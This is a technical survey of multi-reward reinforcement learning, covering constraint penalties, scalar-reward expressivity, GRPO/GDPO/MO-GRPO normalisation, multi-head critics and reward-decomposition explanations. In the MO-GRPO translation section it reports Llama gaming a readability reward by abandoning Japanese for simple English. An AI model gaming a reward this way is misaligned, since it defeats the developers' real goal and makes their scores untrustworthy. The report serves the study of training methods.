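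$$A = A^{\text{food}} - \lambda A^{\text{shock}}, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J^{\text{shock}} - d)\big)$$

where $d$ is the limit. The penalty rises while the average shock is above the limit and falls while it is below. Like any other change of weights, a change in $\lambda$ leaves both critics' predictions valid.

At the junction, the risky option is better while the penalty $\lambda$ is below 1.33, because then $10 - 3\lambda > 6$. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1 and the agent always takes the option that currently scores higher. The penalty rises by 0.2 per update until it reaches 1.4, and the agent switches to the safe option. After that, it repeats a cycle, taking the risky option in one update out of every three. The average shock over the cycle is exactly 1. But if training stops, the final agent will always take the same option, so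 it will either break the limit or give up food it could have had. No fixed penalty solves this, because at 1.33 every mixture of the two options scores the same.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares these approaches on a path-planning problem with an unsafe region between the agent and its target. The agent takes a short cut through part of the region under a fixed penalty, but goes around it when safety has strict priority or a constraint allows no risk.

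### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This reward is a single number, or scalar, which they say can represent attitudes to risk as well as weighted combinations of objectives. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases of reward maximisation.

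Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some solutions and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. They also argue that maximising one number is dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded only for collecting round pebbles and learns to use tools and build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. However, the danger they describe comes from unlimited maximisation, so it also applies to an agent that maximises a weighted sum of twenty components.

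*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which goals a single Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. No such reward can express the goal of choosing different actions in two states when either assignment is acceptable. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so choosing the same action twice is optimal too. A Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" for a similar reason. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward.

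These failures have more to do with the agent's lack of memory than with the number of objectives, because an agent that remembers its first move can be rewarded for repeating it.

Bowling and colleagues identified the exact conditions. A Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: any two prospects can be compared, even if the verdict is a tie.
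- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by that step's discount factor.

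The shock limit violates independence. Always taking the safe option is better than always taking the risky one, because the risky policy breaks the limit. Mixing each policy with the safe one, so that the original policy has a one-third share, reverses this preference. The safe policy is unchanged, but the risky policy becomes a mixture that is the best policy available.

Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule on the components' average returns, then a weighted sum of the components does too. Except in trivial cases, therefore, no single reward is equivalent to maximizing the smallest average return, putting the components in lexicographic priority, or constraining some of them. They also proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce a curved function of the return across all possible histories.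 This contradicts the claim of Silver and colleagues about attitudes to risk, unless the agent's state includes the rewards it has already received. A single reward can then express any nonlinear rule that applies to each episode separately, but not a limit on an average across episodes.

Skalse and Abate's results concern the ranking of all policies. A single reward can make any one fixed policy optimal. For example, the designer could make the balanced delivery policy optimal by rewarding the robot for following that exact route. But the designer would already have to know the best policy. Ranking the others also matters because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal one.

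More recent work focuses on issues other than the number of objectives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward cannot represent goals that can't be compared. A vector can record such goals separately, but the agent still needs a rule for acting on them. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that one reward can cover many drives, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can include how hungry the animal is. They object that bodily drives act as limits, because going too far outside a safe range is lethal.

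That argument works for a limit on an average, such as a maximum acceptable risk of death. It is weaker for lethal levels, which apply within each life. An animal that dies of thirst gains nothing from having had enough water on average, and a reward that stops at death can express this. Hamidi and Deacon also cite the modular agents of Dulberg and colleagues as evidence for keeping objectives separate. But those agents add up their sub-agents' values, so they succeed while pursuing a goal that a single number can express.

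Shakerinava and colleagues replace the single reward with a lexicographic vector. They assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. This breaks the continuity axiom but keeps the independence axiom, and the agent needs just two numbers: the probability of staying safe and the expected reward if it does. They prove that the agent can still find an optimal policy by choosing the best action in each state, whereas a constrained agent may have to randomise. The assumption is the weak point because every car journey carries some risk, so a self-driving car with this preference would stay parked if that were even slightly safer. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice.

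### What to express and what to store

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues asked whether multi-objective reinforcement learning is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. The commenter thought that no single objective would let people inspect the separate values or change how the agent combines them while it is running. Both advantages depend on the agent storing the values separately, and they apply even to a plain weighted sum, which a single reward can express perfectly.

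A delivery robot can also learn to serve both villages equally if its state includes each village's running total and its only reward is the smaller of the two totals at the end of the day. It then needs only one value function, but a predicted minimum of 2 would not show which village is going to be short of food.

Combining signals too early also loses information when the rewards come from people's judgements. *LEMUR* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each kind of feedback, because a single score can mix up distinct criteria.

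## Several rewards in language model training

Developers training language models often give each response several scores and add them up almost immediately. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response to a prompt. When the response ends, programs or reward models score it. For example, a maths response might earn 1 point each for giving a correct answer, following the required format and staying under a length limit. Other systems add a safety score or a list of rubric items, which are criteria such as "answers every part of the question". *GEOMA*, by Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, describes a growing tendency to treat alignment as optimising many rubric scores at once.

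The scores therefore start out as a vector, but they rarely stay separate for long. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes the usual approach as summing all the rewards and giving the training algorithm the total.

### Training with and without a critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the baseline in Huang and colleagues' robot experiments, is an actor-critic algorithm. In language model training, the critic is typically a copy of the model with a value head that outputs one number, according to *Le Critique* (2026). At each position in the response, the critic predicts the reward the finished response will receive.

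Usually the reward arrives only at the last token and the discount is 1, so until then the temporal-difference error is the change in the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 halfway through a proof, and 0.3 after a step that contains an algebra mistake. The error is −0.4, so PPO makes that step less likely. In practice PPO uses generalised advantage estimation, which combines each token's error with those of later tokens, but different tokens can still get different advantages.

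This precision takes a lot of computation because the critic has to process every response and also needs training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic estimates the value of the current policy, so PPO has to update the critic after each batch of responses as the policy changes.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each response's total reward $r_j$ with the rest of the group:

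$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one response in four is correct and gets a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalises the sound steps in a wrong answer as much as the mistake. *Le Critique* describes this loss of detail as the trade-off for avoiding a critic. The resulting system is simpler and often performs better than one with a poorly fitted critic.

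Both algorithms then update the policy by maximising, for each token,

$$\min\big(s\,A,\; \text{clip}(s,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $s$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update. The formula has room for only one advantage per token, so the rewards have to become a single number at some point before this.

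### What summing first loses

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and two responses per prompt. Suppose one response fails on both rewards. The other response might satisfy one of them, for totals of (0, 1), or both, for totals of (0, 2). GRPO assigns the same advantages in the two cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Normalising each reward separately and then adding the results keeps the cases apart:

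| Total rewards | Advantages if summed first | Advantages if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 2) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1.41, 1.41) |

When the better response satisfies both rewards, each reward contributes 0.71. When it satisfies only one, the other reward is the same for both responses and contributes nothing.

A simpler repair is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantages then become (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). But without the division, it makes no difference whether the algorithm handles the rewards separately, because the sum of each reward's distance from its own average equals the total's distance from the average total. Separate normalisation has an effect only because it divides each reward by a different number:

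$$\sum_i \frac{r_{ij} - \text{mean}_i}{\sigma_i} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, r_{ij} - \text{constant}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is reward $i$ for response $j$, $\text{mean}_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation within the group, and the constant is the same for every response. The method therefore still uses a weighted sum, but it recalculates the weights for every prompt.

Suppose a group has one correct response in the wrong format, two wrong responses in the right format, and one response that fails on both. The first three each have a total reward of 1, and GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. Normalising the two rewards separately gives 0.63 to the correct response and 0.37 to each of the two well-formatted ones, because correctness was rarer than good formatting in this group and therefore has the larger weight.

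In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train models to caption images and score each caption for accuracy, completeness and language quality. They prove a general result for continuous rewards. If the rewards are summed before the advantage is computed and the other responses stay the same, all combinations of rewards with the same total get the same advantage.

Separate normalisation can also lose distinctions between responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1. The normalised values of the two rewards are opposite, so with equal weights they cancel and every response gets an advantage of zero, as in GRPO. Liu and colleagues write that their method gives non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately but not of their equally weighted sum.

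### How GDPO works, and its results

The NVIDIA method is called group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO). It has five steps:

1. The model writes $G$ responses to each prompt in a batch, and each response receives a score for every reward.
2. GDPO normalises each reward within the group: $A_{ij} = (r_{ij} - \text{mean}_i)/\sigma_i$.
3. It adds the results, with weights if the designer wants them: $A_j = \sum_i w_i A_{ij}$.
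4. It normalises these sums again across the whole batch, by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.
5. It uses the result as the advantage for every token in the response, in the same clipped update as GRPO.

The fourth step stops the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to train language models to optimise molecules, also found this step important for stability.

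In the first experiment, the researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external software tools. Each response received a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They used four responses per prompt and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
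| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0% may be because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so format barely affects the total. Ordinary GRPO can still teach format from groups in which every response is equally correct, because only format varies there and the division scales it up to full strength. Without the division, the format signal stays weak. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) analyses this effect for a small bonus added to a main reward. When all responses have the same main reward, the bonus's small coefficient approximately cancels and the bonus alone determines the advantages.

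In the mathematics experiment, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for using at most 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 responses per prompt. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained, GRPO, GDPO | Over the length limit: untrained, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
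| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

Training with GDPO shortened the models' responses on AIME and lowered their accuracy less than training with GRPO did. The largest gap in accuracy, 6.3 percentage points, corresponds to about two of the competition's 30 problems. Across all five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one, but it had fewer overlong responses in all fifteen.

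The weights may explain why the effect on length was so consistent. If one response in 16 is too long and half are correct, the standard deviations are 0.25 for length and 0.52 for correctness. GDPO then penalises a response about twice as much for breaking the length limit as for a wrong answer. The penalty for each remaining failure grows as the model gets better at satisfying a reward.

Under both methods, the models first learned to satisfy the length limit while their correctness fell. With GDPO, the smallest model's correctness then kept improving, while with GRPO it began to fall after about 400 steps. Changing the reward weights had surprisingly little effect. On the 7B model, halving the weight on length barely changed how many responses were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the number. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only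 to correct answers.

The coding experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a reward for passing test cases and a length reward for code that passed all of them. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, with similar numbers of overlong responses. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO's rate of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its rate of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

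Other researchers have had mixed results. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used rewards for accuracy and speed to train a language model that writes several tokens at once. When they stopped normalising the two rewards separately, training became noisier and slower, and the peak reward was lower. But *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed.

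### MO-GRPO and the reward with the largest variance

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed normalising each reward separately, without GDPO's second normalisation across the batch. They were trying to solve a different problem. In GRPO, they show, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{k \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_k)}{\sigma_i\, \sigma}$$

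where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total and the group is very large. For uncorrelated rewards this simplifies to $\sigma_i / \sigma$. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The model therefore learns almost entirely from the more variable reward. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

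This can happen even when no two responses have the same total, so it is a separate problem from the ties in the NVIDIA example. Leaving out the division does not help, because multiplying all the advantages by the same number does not change the correlations.

The first test was a simple choice among 50 actions with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, which improved the less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. This shows that normalisation stops a noisy reward from dominating a precise one. The test did not cover conflicting goals, because the same action was best on average for all three rewards.

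Translation is a better test of conflict between rewards. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability (jReadability). The readability reward varied more. GPT-4o mini then compared each model's translations with those it produced before this training. These judgements were not used in training.

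| Model | Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With GRPO, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation, and it scored 0.99 for readability. The same thing happened with Chinese. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

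Two further experiments suggest that a carefully designed sum can do almost as well as MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the share of non-Chinese outputs under GRPO fell to 1.2%, and GRPO won 71.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. In the Japanese task, they estimated each reward's mean and variance once, from earlier data, and kept these values fixed throughout training. This also prevented reward hacking, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They concluded that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating that scale for every group. But the right scale differs between datasets, and MO-GRPO finds it automatically.

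The last test used a reward model that tends to score long responses higher and a second reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the reward model's score and lowered the length reward, while MO-GRPO left both close to where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO's result the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. It could equally mean that the model learned very little, and they did not have an independent judge compare these responses.

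Designers also do not always want rewards to have equal influence. Gupta and colleagues object that GDPO ignores correlations between rewards, so two rubric items that measure nearly the same thing count twice. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains models to act as caregivers, lists as a limitation that GDPO treats safety as one of five reward channels. A response could then offset a poor safety score with good scores on the other channels. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when some rewards matter more than others, as with safety and style. They tested at most two rewards on language tasks.

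### A critic with one head per reward

GDPO and MO-GRPO handle the rewards separately but do not learn to predict them. *Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) uses PPO with a single critic that predicts each reward with its own value head, as in SAC-D. Earlier systems trained either one critic on the total reward or a separate critic for each reward, and separate critics need a lot of memory and compute when each one is a large network.

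*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses a critic of this type. All the heads train together on the sum of their squared errors, and each head's temporal-difference errors $\delta^{(k)}$ give it its own advantages:

$$A^{(k)}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta^{(k)}_{t+l}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the influence of later errors fades, and the sum stops when the episode ends. For a language model that answers questions by searching the web, an irrelevant search could lower the predicted correctness, while a missing tag could lower the predicted format score. GDPO would give every token in the response the same advantage in both cases.

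The ICML paper proves that the multi-head loss has a lower irreducible error than the loss of an ordinary critic. Irreducible error is the error that remains even with the best possible predictions, because the outcome is partly random. Splitting a reward can reduce it. For example, suppose a response has a 50% chance of earning two points, one for correctness and one for format, and otherwise earns nothing. The best prediction of the total is 1, which gives an average squared error of 1. The best prediction for each head is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25 per head, or 0.5 in total.

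But the two heads' predictions also add up to 1, so the split critic's best estimate of the total is no better. A lower error of this kind therefore doesn't guarantee better advantages, and any improvement has to come from how well the critic learns in practice. (With a plain sum of squared errors, the comparison can even go the other way if the rewards tend to move in opposite directions.)

In PPO training on mathematical reasoning and multi-turn search tasks, the multi-head critic consistently improved both the critic's learning and the policy. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar advantage for image generators, where separate heads outperformed a single shared head on all three rewards. The paper suggests that separate heads reduce interference between rewards with different scales and meanings. MacGlashan and colleagues found that heads can also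 interfere with each other through the layers they share, so the benefit may depend on the rewards and the network.

A critic can have several heads without having a separate head for each reward. In *VETTA* (2026), one head estimates the value of whole turns in a conversation and another estimates the value of individual tokens. Neither estimate shows how much of the expected reward comes from correctness and how much comes from format.

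### One number still drives the update

Each method combines the rewards at a different stage:

| Method | When the rewards become one number | Learned value for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one value head | Before the critic learns from them | No |
| GRPO | Before normalising within the group | No |
| GDPO and MO-GRPO | After normalising within the group | No |
| PPO with one head per reward | After calculating each reward's advantage | Yes |

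Keeping the advantages separate for longer would not by itself change the result. In the basic policy update, each advantage multiplies the same gradient:

$$\sum_k w_k A^{(k)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \Big(\sum_k w_k A^{(k)}\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Training on each advantage and adding the updates is therefore the same as training once on their sum.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* gives each objective its own advantage and applies it only to the matching block of the response. If a model writes an answer and then states how confident it is, a reward for correctness could train the answer, and a reward for accurate confidence could train the confidence statement. Each token still has one advantage, but the reward behind it differs between blocks. The method needs responses with clear sections and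 an objective for each section.

The robot paper combines the components later, in the gradients. When the updates for two components conflict, its method removes the conflicting part from the lower-priority update. The parameters still move in one combined direction, but it can be a direction that no sum of advantages for a single action would give.

GRPO and GDPO do not train the language model to predict its separate rewards, so a developer cannot use value heads to tell whether the model chose a phrase for correctness or for length. A multi-head critic does learn these predictions, but the model can write responses without the critic. A developer who wants to inspect the predictions later has to keep the critic after training and check that it is accurate for the final policy.

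## Using the components to explain and debug an agent

At the fork, the value heads give (9, −2.7) for left and (4.5, 0) for right, so it is easy to see that the agent goes left for the food despite the shock. Lunar Lander has nine components and several actions, so a method helps to explain the agent's choices there.

### Why one action beats another

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare two actions by subtracting their component values. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$, the reward difference explanation is the list of differences

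$$\Delta_i(s, a_1, a_2) = Q_i(s, a_1) - Q_i(s, a_2)$$

with one entry per component. Positive entries are advantages of $a_1$ and negative entries are disadvantages. If the components have equal weights, the entries add up to the gap in total value. For left over right at the fork, they are +4.5 for food and −2.7 for shock, a gap of 1.8. Subtraction also removes whatever the two actions have in common. If a lander expects a bonus of 100 whichever engine it fires, the bonus adds 100 to both values and nothing to the difference.

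A long list of differences is still hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the components needed to establish the preference. If the differences are +3, +2, +1 and −4, the explanation can leave out the +1, because the +3 and +2 together already outweigh the −4.

1. Add up the disadvantages, ignoring their signs. The total is $d = 4$.
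2. Take advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$. The first gives 3, which is too little, and the first two give 5. The critical advantages are therefore {3, 2}.
3. Find the disadvantages that make all of these advantages necessary. Without its smallest member, the set adds up to $v = 3$. The smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs 3 is {−4}.

The explanation is the pair of sets {3, 2} and {−4}. If the disadvantages had been −3.5 and −0.5, the second set would contain only −3.5, since its magnitude alone exceeds 3. If an action has no disadvantages, there is nothing to outweigh, so both sets are empty.

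*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, an earlier paper on the same idea by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, measured how short these explanations are in practice. The agent collected fruit on a grid where lightning could strike, with one component for each fruit location and one for lightning. In one state, moving right had disadvantages of 0.20 compared with moving up, and three fruits worth 0.22 were enough to outweigh them. For the vast majority of action pairs, one component was enough. The short explanation shows which action is better but can understate the margin. In the earlier example, the listed advantages exceed the disadvantage by 1, while the full list gives a margin of 2.

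The choice of which actions to explain also matters. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* that a gripper moving left could be heading for any of several objects on that side. Their robot therefore chooses between whole actions, such as picking up the object at a particular point. It has one value network for colour and another for shape. Software turns the reward differences into bar charts and template sentences, which a language model uses to answer questions. The language model works from the numbers in its prompt, so if a value network is wrong, the explanation will be wrong too.

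### How much each component affects the action

Subtraction suits an agent that picks from a short list. When actions are continuous, such as engine thrust, there is no obvious second action to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues instead ask how far the agent's action would move if a component were absent. An exact answer would require training another agent without that component, so their influence metric uses one gradient step:

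$$I_i(s) = \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action, $\lambda$ is a step size and $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total value without component $i$. The two totals differ only by $w_i Q_i$, so the formula simplifies to

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\, |w_i|\, \lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \rVert$$

A component's influence depends on how steeply its value changes with the action, not on how large the value is. Suppose a lander's angle head predicts 100 at every level of thrust. At the current thrust, the velocity head's prediction rises by 6 per unit of thrust and the fuel head's falls by 10. The angle component has by far the largest value but no influence, because changing the thrust doesn't change it. MacGlashan and colleagues usually divide each influence by the total, which here gives 62.5% for fuel and 37.5% for velocity.

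The formula for the gradient step can understate a component's influence. At the action with the highest total value, the components' slopes sum to zero (unless that action is at the edge of the allowed range), so no component's share can exceed 50%. For example, if two components have values $-a^2$ and $-100(a-1)^2$, the best action is 0.99. Removing the second component would move the best action to 0, while removing the first would move it only to 1. Yet their slopes at 0.99 are −1.98 and +1.98, so the metric gives each an influence of 50%. To find out which component determines the action, a designer would have to remove each one in turn and search for the best action again.

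The metric is still useful for following changes over time. During most of one run on the obstacle course for a two-legged robot, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck and stood still. In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty had a lot of influence early in training and less later, while the rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout. These three are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide the agent towards the real goal.

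Juozapaitis and colleagues had noticed the same thing with different algorithms. Even close to the landing pad, where they expected avoiding a crash to matter most, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of speed and distance from the pad. Their agents landed consistently, so the scores did not show this pattern. It matters to a designer because an agent that follows the hints may behave badly where following them does not serve the goal.

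### Faults that the heads exposed

Developers can check a head's predictions against the rewards that follow. MacGlashan and colleagues took a Lunar Lander agent that already landed well and compared each prediction with the discounted reward the agent later received from that component. Most predictions matched, but after touchdown the landing head's prediction stayed flat while the true value kept rising.

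The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations do not change in between. With a reward of 100 and a discount of 0.99, the correct value is 78 when the reward is 25 steps away and 99 when it is one step away. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot predict both values.

The researchers added an input that measures how long the lander has been still. They then trained two new networks, one with the extra input and one without, on 2,000 recorded episodes to predict the landing return, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The extra input cut the root-mean-square error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true return from 0.52 to 0.996. Comparing total value with total return might also have revealed a mismatch, but it would not have shown that the mismatch involved the landing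 reward.

Some errors are visible without any such comparison because the predicted value is impossible. Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive values for penalty components in their own-best-action agent, although penalties can never add up to a positive number. In a single value function, a positive value would have looked normal. They traced the problem to Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes during training. Adam could push a prediction slightly above zero early on, and bootstrapping then carried the error into later targets, where it grew.

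MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder case, in which predictions of the crash penalty drifted above and below zero once the agent had learned to land. They capped the head's training target at zero,

$$y_{\text{crash}} = \min\big(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

and penalised any positive prediction. The predictions then stayed negative, but the agent didn't learn to land any better. An obvious error in a head is therefore not necessarily what is holding the agent back.

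In the third case, the heads helped explain bad behaviour. Early in training on the obstacle course, a robot that moves at random is far more likely to fall over than to walk, so it can learn to stand still. The falling penalty had the most influence at this stage, and the head for forward movement predicted almost no progress. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. Over the first 200,000 training updates, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress than robots with a constant weight.

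This is the most convincing of the three cases, because acting on the diagnosis changed the behaviour as predicted. But the robots also learned to walk without the schedule, though more slowly. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their tools, and did not test whether seeing the heads helps designers find faults faster.

### User studies of reward bars

Two groups of researchers have tested whether component values help people who are not experts to understand an agent.

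For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. One group saw reward bars, which are bar charts of each action's component values. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone watched the same agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and their group's explanation, if any. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

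Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a benefit from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The accuracy of people's predictions, however, varied widely between decision points, and no group improved with practice. At three points, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best, which may have been partly because the explanations gave too much information. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) report that people who saw reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps, with a moderate effect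 size of 0.54.

The reward bars did help some people find a fault. The agent's heads predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units, even for actions that attacked an enemy. Eight participants mentioned this, all of them among the about 60 who had seen the bars. The fault arose because the agent learned with Sarsa, so its values included the effects of random attacks it made during exploration. The finished agent no longer made those attacks. The bars therefore showed accurately how the agent chose its actions, which was by adding up those values, but they predicted the results of those actions poorly.

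Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) set an easier task in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained several agents with different priorities and asked people which of two reward components each agent prioritized. One study used a driving simulation, with 127 participants after screening, and the other used Pac-Man, with 159. Half the conditions included reward bars. Participants saw either a random sample of moments or a summary made by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks states where the choice of action makes a big difference.

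Reward bars improved accuracy in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped only in Pac-Man, and adding them to the bars brought no overall improvement. They may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and these were the shares of correct answers about it:

| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS moments |
|---|---|---|
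| No reward bars | 18% | 26% |
| Reward bars | 44% | 55% |

These results are clearer than those of Anderson and colleagues, but the task suited the method. As Septon and colleagues acknowledge, someone who wants to know whether an agent gives more weight to speed or lane changes can almost read the answer off the bars. The Pac-Man study is also somewhat circular, because the researchers determined each agent's true priorities partly from its $Q$-values, which the bars display.

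The agents in both studies used the own-best-action rule, whose values can differ greatly from what the agent will actually receive. Participants could still use these values to rank the agent's priorities, which suggests that success on this task is weak evidence that the values were accurate.

### What the labels cover

A designer chooses the names of reward bars, such as "crash" and "fuel", but each head learns whatever number its channel delivers. If the crash channel fires only when the lander's body touches the ground, the crash head will predict nothing about a broken leg. In the cleaning example of Skalse and colleagues, the robot's reward covers only the attic, so there would be no bar for the kitchen. An explanation could then look complete while leaving out most of what the owner wanted.

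The usefulness of an explanation also depends on how finely the designer divides the reward. Lunar Lander's standard reward has a single shaping term. Juozapaitis and colleagues had to split it into angle, leg contact, distance and velocity before they could see that distance and velocity dominated the agent's choices near the pad.

When a reward arrives as a single number, an algorithm can try to learn its components, but the total does not determine them. A reward of 7 could be 10 for food and −3 for shock, or 7 for food and 0 for shock, and both splits predict the total perfectly. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) narrow the possibilities by training each component to depend on a small part of the state that overlaps little with the parts used by the others.

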